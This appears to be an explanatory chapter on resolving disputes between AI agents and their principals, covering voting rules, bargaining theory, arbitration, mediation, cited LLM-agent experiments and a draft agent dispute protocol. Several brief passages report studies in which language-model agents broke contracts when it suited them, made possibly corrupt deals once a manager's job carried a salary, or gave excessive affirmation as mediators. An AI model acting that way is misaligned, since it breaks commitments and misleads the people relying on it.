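With more than two outcomes, voting still works well if the agents' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the outcomes lie along a line and each agent has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose three agents decide how full to keep a battery, and their ideal levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. The agents at 50% and 90% prefer the median, 50%, to anything lower, and the agents at 20% and 50% prefer it to anything higher, so it wins a majority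 vote against every other level. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median always does this when preferences are single-peaked and the number of agents is odd.

The median rule is also strategy-proof. The agent at 20% can't change the result by reporting 0%, and if it reports 60%, the result moves to 60%, further from its preferred level. An average would reward exaggeration, because the agent at 90% could raise the result from 53.3% to 56.7% by reporting 100%. The formula that averages two programs' proposals in the battery simulation has the same weakness.

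With only two agents, neither vote is the middle one, so Hervé Moulin proposed in 1980 adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ballot. The middle vote of the three then wins. If the utility sets the phantom's ballot at its default of 60% and its two programs want 20% and 90%, the result is 60%. If they want 70% and 90%, it is 70%. The default wins whenever one program wants more than it and the other wants less.

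The median rule works only when the outcomes fit on a line, and in many disputes they do not. When three outcomes fit on a line, the middle one is never an agent's last choice. Speed, cost and safety do not fit, because each is the last choice of one agent. The median also does not depend on what is at stake, so the result is still 50% even if the agent at 90% runs a hospital's backup supply. A principal can manipulate the result by registering agents under false names. Two more agents at 90% change the ballots to 20, 50, 90, 90 and 90, which raises the median to 90%.

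Approval voting suits agents that care only about whether an outcome is acceptable, such as the network programs that need a measurement to stay within a range. Each agent approves as many outcomes as it likes, and the outcome with the most approvals wins. An agent that considers all acceptable outcomes equally good does best by voting honestly, but one that prefers some of them to others may gain by approving only its favourites.

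### Deciding by a random ballot

Another strategy-proof method draws one agent's ballot at random and adopts its first choice. An agent gains nothing by misreporting its first choice, because its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and that choice is then adopted. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more outcomes, every strategy-proof lottery based on rankings works this way if it never selects an outcome that all the agents rank below the same alternative. Such lotteries can differ only in each agent's chance of being drawn.

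A good compromise may have no chance of winning a random ballot. Suppose each of three agents has a favorite plan worth 100 to it and nothing to the others, and a fourth plan is worth 90 to everyone. The random ballot gives each agent an expected value of 33.3, while the fourth plan would give each 90. A random ballot is therefore better for breaking deadlocks than for choosing policies.

### Experiments with language models as voters

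*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a simulated referendum on transport policies, which comes closer than most studies to a vote over conflicting goals. GPT-4o agents represented Chicago's 77 community areas and either ranked five policies, approved five, or approved as many as they liked. The same policy came first under all three rules, though unlimited approval spread the votes more widely and gave quite different results below first place. The agreement on the winner is reassuring, but one model produced all 77 votes, so the simulation may have understated how much real communities disagree.

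The rule for deadlocks can matter more than the rule for counting votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes software that supports simple, ranked, approval and cumulative voting. In cumulative voting, each agent divides 25 points among the answers. If a vote doesn't produce a decision, the agents discuss the question and vote again. When they run out of rounds, the software uses the first agent's solution. If A, B and C each kept voting for their first choice, A's choice, speed, would win because A came first on the list.

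Other experiments use questions with right answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares four voting methods with three levels of required agreement (more than 50%, more than 66%, and unanimity) on knowledge and reasoning tasks. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in tests of legal reasoning, voting worked significantly better than consensus for models with 8 billion parameters, while consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion or more. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong.

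That result is a reason to collect weaker models' votes before they talk to each other. It does not show which method is fairer when agents want different things, because a principal's preference for speed, unlike a wrong answer, is not an error that debate might reveal. Votes on verdicts, where there is a right answer, raise separate questions of reliability.

### Weighted sums

Rankings leave out how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another. If agents report numbers, called utilities, a program can add them up. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under certain conditions a joint decision has to maximise a weighted sum:

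W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is agent i's utility and wᵢ is its weight. The theorem assumes that each agent's preferences cover gambles as well as certain outcomes and satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so numbers can represent them. It also assumes that the joint preferences satisfy the same axioms and rank two gambles equally whenever every agent is indifferent between them. If the joint preferences also rank one gamble above another whenever every agent strictly prefers it, no weight has to be negative and at least one is positive.

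Neither the theorem nor the agents' utility numbers determine the weights. In expected-utility theory, the zero point and unit of each agent's scale are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose option X gives two agents 10 and 0, and option Y gives them 4 and 5. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 9. Multiplying the second agent's utilities by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but Y then wins by 54 to 10. Dividing that agent's weight by ten would cancel the change, but deciding whether to do so requires knowing which scale is right.

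Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when agents report numerically how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, if those numbers cannot be compared between agents.

A program could rescale each agent's values so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. If X and Y are the only options, each then totals 1. If the second agent adds option Z, worth 0 to the first agent and 5 to itself before rescaling, Z is no better than Y for either agent. But Z becomes the first agent's new worst option, which raises Y's score for that agent from 0 to 0.4. Y's total rises to 1.4 and it wins. An agent can therefore influence the decision by proposing an option that nobody would choose.

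Grades have a similar problem. If agents rate outcomes as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", a program can compare the median grades, but only if the words mean the same to every agent. Otherwise, one strict grader can make an outcome look worse than it is. Taking the median gives agents no reason to misstate a grade if they care only about the resulting grade, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can have a reason to do so once the grades decide a winner.

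Companies can often use money as the common unit. If the figures for X and Y are dollars and the agents can pay each other, they should choose X. The first agent could then pay the second $5.50, leaving them with $4.50 and $5.50, which is more than either would get under Y. When privacy or safety is at stake, a dollar figure is only somebody's judgement of what it is worth.

### Bargaining from a fallback

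John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that does not need a common scale. It needs the set of utility pairs that the two agents can reach together, including by drawing lots, and a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what they get if they fail to agree. The set must be closed and bounded, and contain at least one pair that is better for both agents than disagreement. Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies four axioms:

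- **Efficiency:** No feasible outcome is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same utility.
- **Scale invariance:** Changing the zero point or the unit of an agent's scale does not change the outcome.
- **Independence:** If the agents lose some options but keep the chosen one and the same disagreement point, they still choose it.

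The rule selects the outcome, no worse than disagreement for either agent, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

The table applies this product to X and Y, with a disagreement point of zero for both agents.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| X, agent 2's scale multiplied by ten | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y, agent 2's scale multiplied by ten | 4 | 50 | 54 | 200 |

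Y has the largest product on either scale, because multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. If the agents may draw lots, the full solution is to choose X with probability 1/6 and Y otherwise, which gives expected utilities of 5 and about 4.17 on the original scale. This probability is the same on both scales.

The result depends heavily on what each agent gets if they fail to agree, which is its fallback. If two agents are dividing $100 and both have a fallback of nothing, the Nash solution gives each $50. If the first agent finds another deal worth $40, the solution maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the first agent's share, and gives that agent $70. In both cases, each agent gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the $100.

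An agent therefore has a reason to improve its fallback even if it never uses it. If the other deal cost $15 to arrange, the first agent would still come out $5 ahead, while the two agents together would be $15 worse off. Merely claiming to have another offer would cost even less, and the Nash solution includes no check on such claims. In a dispute inside one organisation, the owner chooses the fallback. If the battery sits idle whenever the cost program and the reserve program fail to agree, whichever program loses less from that has the advantage.

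The split also depends on the agents' attitudes to risk. If both fallbacks are zero and the second agent's utility is the square root of its money, which makes it cautious about gambles, it receives only $33.33 of the $100. A principal could therefore gain by having its agent appear more willing to take risks than the principal is.

The axiom of independence is the most open to dispute. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each agent should instead get the same fraction of the highest utility it could achieve. With X and Y, that rule gives X a probability of 3/8, for expected utilities of 6.25 for the first agent and about 3.13 for the second. The first agent prefers this rule and the second prefers Nash's, so they would have to agree on a rule before they knew which one would give them more.

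### When principals expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but principals that share an agent may have different forecasts, for example of demand. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are not good enough in that case. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) later developed the result.

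In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy before they see the cake.

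No fixed weights give both principals 27. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, the robot gives the whole cake to Bob, and if it is above 2/3, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice. Between those values, it splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two of these choices but still cannot give both principals 27.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off, with each judging by its own beliefs at the start. Critch and Russell prove that a policy has this property only if, at every step, it chooses the action that maximises

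w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Pⱼ is the probability that principal j's beliefs gave to what the agent has observed so far, given the agent's own actions. Eⱼ is the utility that principal j would now expect from the action. Weight thus shifts towards the principal whose predictions come true. With equal starting weights, a red cake makes Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's, and she gets all of it.

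Desai and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that 20% would fail. In a grid where every move succeeded, the agent started towards the second principal's goal but turned towards the first's after eight moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8, so eight successes multiplied it by about six. In a grid where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and it permanently lost all influence over the agent.

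The losing side may also want to leave. In the first test, the second principal's estimate of its future reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A joint agent therefore needs a contract that still binds a principal who has lost the bet. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already adjusted their own in response.

A deeper objection is that both principals' approval doesn't prove the policy is good. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the equal split produces 40, if their utilities are comparable. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because each expects to win it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this spurious unanimity and gives the example of two men who agree to a duel because each overestimates his chances. Sharing evidence first, where the principals can, would usually be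 better than writing their disagreement into the agent.

### Who may set the weights

Every method of combining objectives requires someone to set the weights, the agenda, the phantom ballot or the fallback in advance. Within one organisation, that decision belongs to the owner. An agent should not set its own weight, for the same reason it should not set its own budget in an auction. Independent companies have to agree on the weights in a contract or accept those in a marketplace's terms. Which choices a person should make directly depends on the stakes.

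Equal votes serve the group well only when the voters' stakes are similar. Suppose a proposal would gain two principals $10 each and cost a third $100. A majority vote would approve it, for a combined loss of $80. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, for a choice between two options, votes in proportion to each voter's stake give the highest total benefit. With weights of 10, 10 and 100, the proposal would fail. But principals have an incentive to overstate their stakes, so the weights should be based on something the others can check, such as the value of a contract or the capacity each principal has paid for. Weights should also be assigned to principals rather than agents, so that a principal can't gain votes by registering more agents.

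Agents could also elect a decision-maker, but the evidence for this approach is poor. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of language-model agents voted on their manager. Groups built from a single model never replaced their manager, because the challengers split the opposition vote. Groups of different models replaced theirs 8.3% of the time, with the role passing back and forth between Claude and Grok.

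Vote-splitting is a known flaw of counting only first choices. If 34% of voters prefer the incumbent and the other 66% rank the incumbent last but divide equally between two challengers, the incumbent wins. Approval voting or a runoff might have produced more turnover in the study. But a better ballot would not have addressed the study's other finding, that some models began making deals with other agents only once the manager's job carried a salary. The study found it hard to tell from the outside whether a given deal was good management or corruption.

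## Negotiation, mediation and arbitration compared

When either side can call in an arbiter, the ruling they expect becomes their fallback in negotiation. Suppose the retailer and the translation firm disagree about how much of the $2,000 is due, and both expect an arbiter to award the firm $1,200. If arbitration costs each side $100, the firm should accept anything above $1,100, and the retailer should agree to pay anything below $1,300.

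That $200 range equals the two sides' combined costs, and it can disappear if they are too optimistic. If the firm expects an award of $1,350 and the retailer expects $1,050, the firm will accept no less than $1,250 and the retailer will offer no more than $1,150. They will go to the arbiter even though a settlement would have saved them $200 in total. If neither side minds risk, they can settle only when their expectations differ by less than the total cost of a ruling. An automated ruling that cost each side $1 would leave a range of $2, so cheap adjudication could increase the number of disputes that need a ruling. Dislike of risk makes settlement more likely, because a cautious party will give up some money to avoid an uncertain award.

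### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbiter may choose any outcome. This can discourage concessions if the parties expect the arbiter to split the difference. If the retailer offers $1,000 and the firm asks for $1,400, the midpoint is $1,200. If the firm lowers its demand to $1,300, the midpoint falls to $1,150, so the firm loses $50 by compromising.

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure and the arbiter must choose one of the two, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) notes that Major League Baseball has used this procedure since the 1970s, and that American law has applied it to some medical bills since 2022.

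Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that the procedure does not bring the two offers together. In their model, the arbiter has an ideal award in mind and picks the offer closer to it. The parties do not know the ideal award, but they know its probability distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that it is below x, and f(x) the corresponding density. If the payer offers a, the claimant asks for b, and m is the midpoint (a + b)/2, the expected award is

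E = a F(m) + b (1 − F(m))

The claimant chooses b to make E as large as possible, and the payer chooses a to make it as small as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

1 − F(m) = ½ (b − a) f(m) and F(m) = ½ (b − a) f(m)

The right-hand sides are equal, so F(m) = ½, which means that the midpoint of the offers is the median of the arbiter's possible ideal awards. It follows that b − a = 1/f(m). For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

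b − a = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the offers are about 87.5 and 112.5, and each has an even chance of winning. If the claimant raised its demand to 120, its chance of winning would fall to about 35% and the expected award would drop from 100 to 99. If it lowered its demand to 105, it would win about 65% of the time, but the expected award would still fall, to 98.8.

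The offers move closer together as the arbiter becomes more predictable. With a standard deviation of 1, the offers would be about 98.7 and 101.3. An AI judge that gave nearly the same ruling every time could therefore bring the two sides' offers close together, even if its rulings were consistently wrong.

Final-offer arbitration rules out both moderate and extreme awards. In the example, the award is always 12.5 away from the mean, so it varies more than a conventional award, which has a standard deviation of 10. Supporters hoped this extra risk would persuade more parties to settle.

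In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986), Brams and Merrill later proposed combining the two procedures. If the arbiter's ideal award lies between the offers, the closer offer wins. If it lies outside them, the arbiter imposes the ideal award. An extreme offer therefore no longer protects a party from an even worse award. In theory, both offers converge on the median of the distribution of the arbiter's ideal award when that distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

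### Dispute rates in the laboratory

Experiments with people have mostly contradicted the hope that final-offer arbitration would produce more settlements. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues simulated the arbiter by drawing awards from the same distribution under final-offer and conventional arbitration (*An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, 1990; published in *Econometrica*, 1992). Pairs failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbiter and pairs who failed to agree lost everything. They were also rarer under conventional arbitration when the awards varied more, which is tentative evidence that the participants disliked risk.

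Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, identified a weakness in that experiment. Participants in the conventional version saw 100 awards drawn from the arbiter's distribution, while those in the final-offer version saw pairs of offers and which one won. The final-offer record hides the arbiter's most extreme views, so the arbiter may have seemed more predictable to them.

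Dickinson gave everyone the same kind of record. Forty-eight pairs of students played 20 rounds, with two minutes in each to divide $2. They played five rounds under each of the three arbitration procedures and five in which a deadlock left both students with nothing. Disputes were again rarest without arbitration. Among the three procedures, they were rarest under conventional arbitration and most common under the combined one, although theory predicted that the combined procedure would make offers converge. The advantage of conventional over final-offer arbitration was no longer statistically significant after Dickinson controlled for each pair's characteristics and history of disputes.

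The average gap between participants' final offers was close to what theory predicts. Dickinson reports a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations in both this experiment and the earlier one. But Kim, Promi and colleagues, in an experiment published in the *Southern Economic Journal*, found that offers were generally less aggressive than theory predicts when the arbiter's view depended on the strength of each side's case.

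Dickinson attributes the disputes to optimism. In further experiments with thirty pairs, participants who wanted a low award expected 466 on average, while those who wanted a high one expected 524, even though both groups had information about past awards. Final-offer arbitration can make this worse, because an optimist expects to win with an ambitious offer. The participants were students, and AI agents may have different biases. An agent could test its case on a published AI judge before negotiating, but the test would mislead it if the agent lacked the other side's evidence.

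The timing of the offers also matters. Dorobiala and colleagues ran 1,530 negotiations in which only the claimant knew whether its case was strong or weak. When the parties negotiated first and submitted final offers only if they failed to agree, 56% of negotiations ended in a dispute. The dispute rate was 37% when they submitted final offers before negotiating, which was not significantly different from the 41% under conventional arbitration.

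The American Arbitration Association's default rules resemble the more successful version, since the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing and can still settle. A marketplace for agents could likewise reveal both offers and then allow time for a deal.

Giving the parties a non-binding recommendation before the ruling can also reduce disputes. Dickinson's review *Alternative dispute resolution*, published by IZA World of Labor, describes experiments in which such a recommendation lowered dispute rates even when the participants knew the arbiter would ignore it. The recommendation gave them a figure to settle on and probably made them less optimistic.

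### When a mediator does as well as an arbitrator

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, proved that under certain conditions an arbitrator who can enforce an award has no advantage over a mediator who can only recommend a settlement. They wrote about wars between states, but their model also fits other disputes in which each side has private information about its strength and a fight would destroy part of what is at stake.

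Suppose two companies dispute $100, and a court case would cost $20 of it. Each has a 40% chance of having strong evidence and otherwise has weak evidence, and only the company knows which. In court, two companies with equally strong evidence would get $40 each. If one had strong evidence and the other weak, they would get $60 and $20. A company with strong evidence would refuse an even split of the $100 because it expects $52 from court.

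The arbitrator or mediator asks each company in private how strong its evidence is. The table applies the model's formulas to this made-up example.

| Reports | Arbitrator's binding award | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | $50 each | $50 each |
| One strong, one weak | $57.50 to the strong company, $42.50 to the weak one | 75% of the time, $60 to the strong company and $40 to the weak one; otherwise $50 each |
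| Both strong | 37.5% of the time, $50 each; otherwise they go to court | Same as the arbitrator |

The risk of going to court deters a weak company from claiming to be strong, because it would get only $20 against an opponent that really is strong.

If the mediator proposed the arbitrator's award of $57.50, the strong company would learn that the other company was weak and go to court for $60. The mediator instead proposes sometimes $60 and sometimes $50, for the same average of $57.50. A strong company that receives a proposal of $50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Both are equally likely, so it would expect (60 + 40)/2 = $50 in court and has no reason to refuse. Under either procedure, the companies go to court 10% of the time.

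This result depends on confidentiality. If the companies told each other their strength in a single simultaneous exchange, they would go to court 13.3% of the time under the best arrangement that kept them honest. A weak company has more reason to bluff when admitting its weakness would lead its opponent to demand $60.

The mediator must also be impartial and able to commit to sometimes giving up. If it always kept seeking a settlement after both sides claimed to be strong, bluffing would carry no risk. Hörner and colleagues argue that without this commitment, mediation may do no better than direct talks. The private information must concern who would win. In a model where each side knew only its own cost of fighting, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation.

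Software could make the mediator's commitment credible if both sides can inspect the code, but a language model that always looks for one more compromise would undermine it. Ordinary code should make the random choice between proposals, for the same reason it should draw lottery tickets. Confidentiality is harder to combine with an audit, because a full record of the private reports would reveal what the mediator must keep secret.

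### AI mediators for people

Confidential interviews can also uncover better deals. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After some of the pairs reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side separately and proposed a revised agreement, which took effect only if both sides agreed to it. Both accepted 87% of the time.

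People had a reason to be open with the AI mediator because it came in after they had agreed on a deal. A buyer with an urgent launch date would hide it while the price was undecided, but could safely reveal it afterwards. The mediator's proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Pairs without the mediator had no chance to revise their deals, so some of the difference may come from having a second look rather than from the proposals.

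Older software did worse at the revision stage. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs reached inefficient deals. Of these, 52 entered the revision stage and only 21 improved their agreement. The software did not let people update the preferences they had stated before the negotiation.

An AI mediator can also help before the talks. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared a system built from language models with professional mediators in preparing people for a negotiation. Participants reported similar trust and confidence in both, and the system's error in inferring their preferences was 36% lower than the mediators'. However, the system's first version gave excessive affirmation in 36.6% of cases. New instructions reduced this to 16.8%, about the same as the human mediators' rate.

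### Three procedures on a power grid

Poudel and colleagues, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, compared negotiation, mediation and a fixed formula on the same dispute between two AI agents. The agents, one for the cost program and one for the reserve program, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and disagreed about how to use two diesel generators and two batteries. The researchers ran each procedure 20 times for the same simulated evening hour.

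In the first procedure, the agents exchanged offers directly. In the second, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the third, a program calculated a weighted average of the proposals in each round. If agent i proposes xᵢ,ₖ in round k, the average is

cₖ = (w₁,ₖ x₁,ₖ + w₂,ₖ x₂,ₖ) / (w₁,ₖ + w₂,ₖ)

Both weights are 1 for the opening proposals (k = 0). After that,

wᵢ,ₖ = |xᵢ,₀ − cₖ₋₁| / |xᵢ,ₖ − cₖ₋₁|

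where the bars mean distance. An agent's weight is therefore the distance from its opening proposal to the last average, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that average. The formula is meant to reward compromise, since an agent gains weight by moving closer. If the agents have not agreed after ten rounds, the last average takes effect.

The success score in the table is 1 if a program gets its best possible result and 0 if it gets its worst.

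| Procedure | Cost program | Reserve program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Weighted formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Simple average of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Direct negotiation scored higher on average than the formula for both programs. The mediator did slightly better for the reserve program, but the cost program gained almost nothing over a simple average.

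Poudel and colleagues conclude that direct negotiation was the most efficient procedure, and that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer. They judge fairness by how evenly the two programs shared the sacrifice in individual trials. The average scores do not show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two programs' averages is the same for direct negotiation and the formula, and largest for the mediator. The conclusion could still be true, because unfair trials can cancel out in the averages. If one program scored 0.9 and the other 0.4, and the scores were reversed in the next trial, both would average 0.65.

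The paper describes one trial of each procedure in detail. Direct negotiation took five rounds, mediation took nine, and the formula reached the ten-round limit without agreement. In the formula's trial, the reserve agent had reduced its flexibility setting from 0.3 to 0.02 because it would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The results may differ with other models or at other hours. Both agents also had instructions to compromise, which an agent for a rival company might not have.

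### Why the formula can reward exaggeration

The weighted formula has a flaw when two agents dispute a single quantity. The following analysis is original to this text.

Suppose the agents open at a and b, with a below b. The first average, c, is the midpoint, so both openings are the same distance D from it. In the next round, the first agent proposes c − d₁ and the second proposes c + d₂. Their weights are D/d₁ and D/d₂, so the new average is

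c + (−(D/d₁) d₁ + (D/d₂) d₂) / (D/d₁ + D/d₂) = c + (−D + D) / (D/d₁ + D/d₂) = c

The average has not changed, and the same calculation applies in every later round. If an agent proposes exactly c, the procedure stops there. The result is therefore the midpoint of the opening positions, unless an agent moves past it.

For example, suppose one agent first asks to charge a battery at 100 kilowatts (−100) and the other asks to discharge it at 100 kilowatts (+100). The midpoint is zero. If the first agent then moves to −20 and the second only to +80, their weights are 5 and 1.25. The weighted average is (−100 + 100)/6.25 = 0, so the first agent gains nothing from its larger concession.

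An agent does gain by exaggerating its opening. If the second agent opens at 200 instead of 100, the midpoint rises from zero to 50, and no later concession by either agent changes it as long as each stays on its own side. The second agent could get its ideal rate of 100 by opening at 300. Averaging the openings would give the same results without any rounds of negotiation. Limits on what an agent may propose reduce the problem, but an agent whose true ideal is at the limit cannot exaggerate in response.

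This result does not apply directly to the power grid experiment, which had several contested quantities. An agent could concede on diesel but not on the batteries, and the two agents' proposals did not have to lie in opposite directions from the average. The final settings were far from the initial midpoint, with very little diesel power and some battery discharge. The agents also had little room to exaggerate about the batteries, because each already wanted to run them at full power in its own direction.

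### Mediation and contracts among AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside arrangements could get six language models to cooperate. It used four games in which every player does better if all cooperate, but each has a reason not to. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

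Under one arrangement, players could let a "mediator" choose their moves by a published rule, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, and otherwise defect". The mediator's choice binds any player that delegates, so this is closer to arbitration by consent than to mediation in the usual sense. Under another arrangement, players could sign a contract that moved points between them. If anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 point instead of 3, so cooperation becomes the better choice. The agents proposed the rules and contracts themselves, then chose among them by approval voting.

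The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with full histories | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with only the partner's own history | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
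| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, mediation, contracts and repeated play can all sustain full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. Under mediation, the older GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average, and a version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.87. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned the most, the shares under mediation and contracts rose to almost 1. The study covered more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of players played each game only three times under each arrangement, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single combination.

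The games were simple, and the software carried out every contract automatically. Agents may behave differently when they can break their promises. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then had to perform them. The agents got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions, left out useful provisions for changing circumstances, and broke contracts when it suited them.

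*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts between agents with private information, found that more capable models captured more of the available value and were less likely to accept deals that left them worse off. But a better negotiator can still profit from breaking a deal, so contracts between capable models also need enforcement.

A mediator's results also depend partly on how the agents negotiate. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) gave simulated parties fixed strategies, one of which was to avoid engaging with the dispute. When agents with that strategy could revise it during the talks, their satisfaction score rose from 29.53 to 53.05 with a DeepSeek model and from 61.90 to 68.16 with a GLM model. Testing a mediator with cooperative agents may therefore overstate how well it would handle a stubborn one.

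## From filing to payment in a commercial dispute between agents

If the retailer and the translation firm cannot settle their dispute, one of them has to file a claim, someone has to rule on it, and the $2,000 has to go to whoever is entitled to it. Stone's draft Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) describes how this could work for transactions between American businesses.

No standards body has endorsed ADRP. Stone's draft has no working group or responsible director at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Stone intended the first version, from April 2026, to become a standard, but the September version is intended for publication only as information. It expires on 8 March 2027. The draft calls for a 90-day trial before launch but reports no results from one. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the pool of arbitrators.

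### One claim from start to finish

In the draft's worked example, a small business sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but its order does not name a state, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The claim goes through these steps:

1. Before its agent starts trading, each company signs an arbitration mandate. This file names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees, and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. A company may replace its mandate later, but the old one still governs transactions already under way.
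2. A payment firm holds the buyer's $250 in escrow. If the buyer does not object within 72 hours, the hotel gets the money.
3. The buyer's agent notices the problem and sends its principal a flag, which is a short signed warning. The flag starts no proceedings and lapses after 72 hours.
4. The buyer files the dispute and pays a fee of 10% of the transaction's value, or $25. It could also have filed without a flag.
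5. A program draws the arbitrators at random from the pool, in a way that anyone can check afterwards.
6. Both sides submit evidence. The buyer provides its order and its agent's log. The hotel's side points out that the order contained no acceptance criteria.
7. A panel of AI arbitrators, which has four hours to rule, finds that the order was ambiguous. It awards 70% of the money to the buyer and 30% to the hotel.
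8. A program checks the ruling's signature and the arbitrator's credentials, and the payment firm sends $175 to the buyer and $75 to the hotel.
9. Either side may appeal within 12 hours to five new arbitrators, whose ruling is final.

The ruling does not alter the agent's log. Both stay on record, and the payment program follows the latest valid ruling.

The draft allows more time for larger transactions and assigns them to human arbitrators. The table shows the draft's settings for the hotel room and the translation order.

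| | Hotel room | Translation order |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $250 | $2,000 |
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | $25 | $200 |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Appeal fee | $37.50 | $300 |
| Length of escrow | 7 days | 21 days |

It is unclear whether payment waits for the 12-hour appeal period to end. In the example, payment follows directly from the ruling, and the draft's list of stages ends with settlement and includes no appeal. If the payment firm pays the buyer before the period ends, a hotel that wins on appeal will have to recover the $175 from the buyer. The seven days of escrow would leave time to wait, but the draft does not require the firm to do so.

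### Which claims code can check

ADRP divides claims into those that a program can decide from records and those that turn on meaning or quality.

| For code | For arbitrators |
|---|---|
| The log has a broken hash chain or a bad signature | The work does not meet the acceptance criteria |
| The agent exceeded the limits of its order | The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory |
| The agent's credentials had expired or its principal had revoked them | The work arrived late |
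| The timestamps are in an impossible order | The work meets the criteria but does not serve the buyer's purpose |
| An outside data source contradicts the log | |

A program may also decide a claim about lateness if the order states the deadline. The translation order stated one, but someone would first have to decide which company's record to trust and what "due at noon" means.

Every filing must declare a type of claim, and the software must reclassify or reject a filing whose evidence does not fit that type. Stone expects dishonest parties to try declaring the wrong type, for example by presenting a complaint about quality as a fault in the log.

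The draft does not explain how a program would decide the claims in the first column. It bars arbitrators from hearing them and assigns them to a function that it specifies line by line. But that function takes an arbitrator's signed ruling as input and only checks that the ruling is genuine, so it cannot decide a case that no arbitrator has heard.

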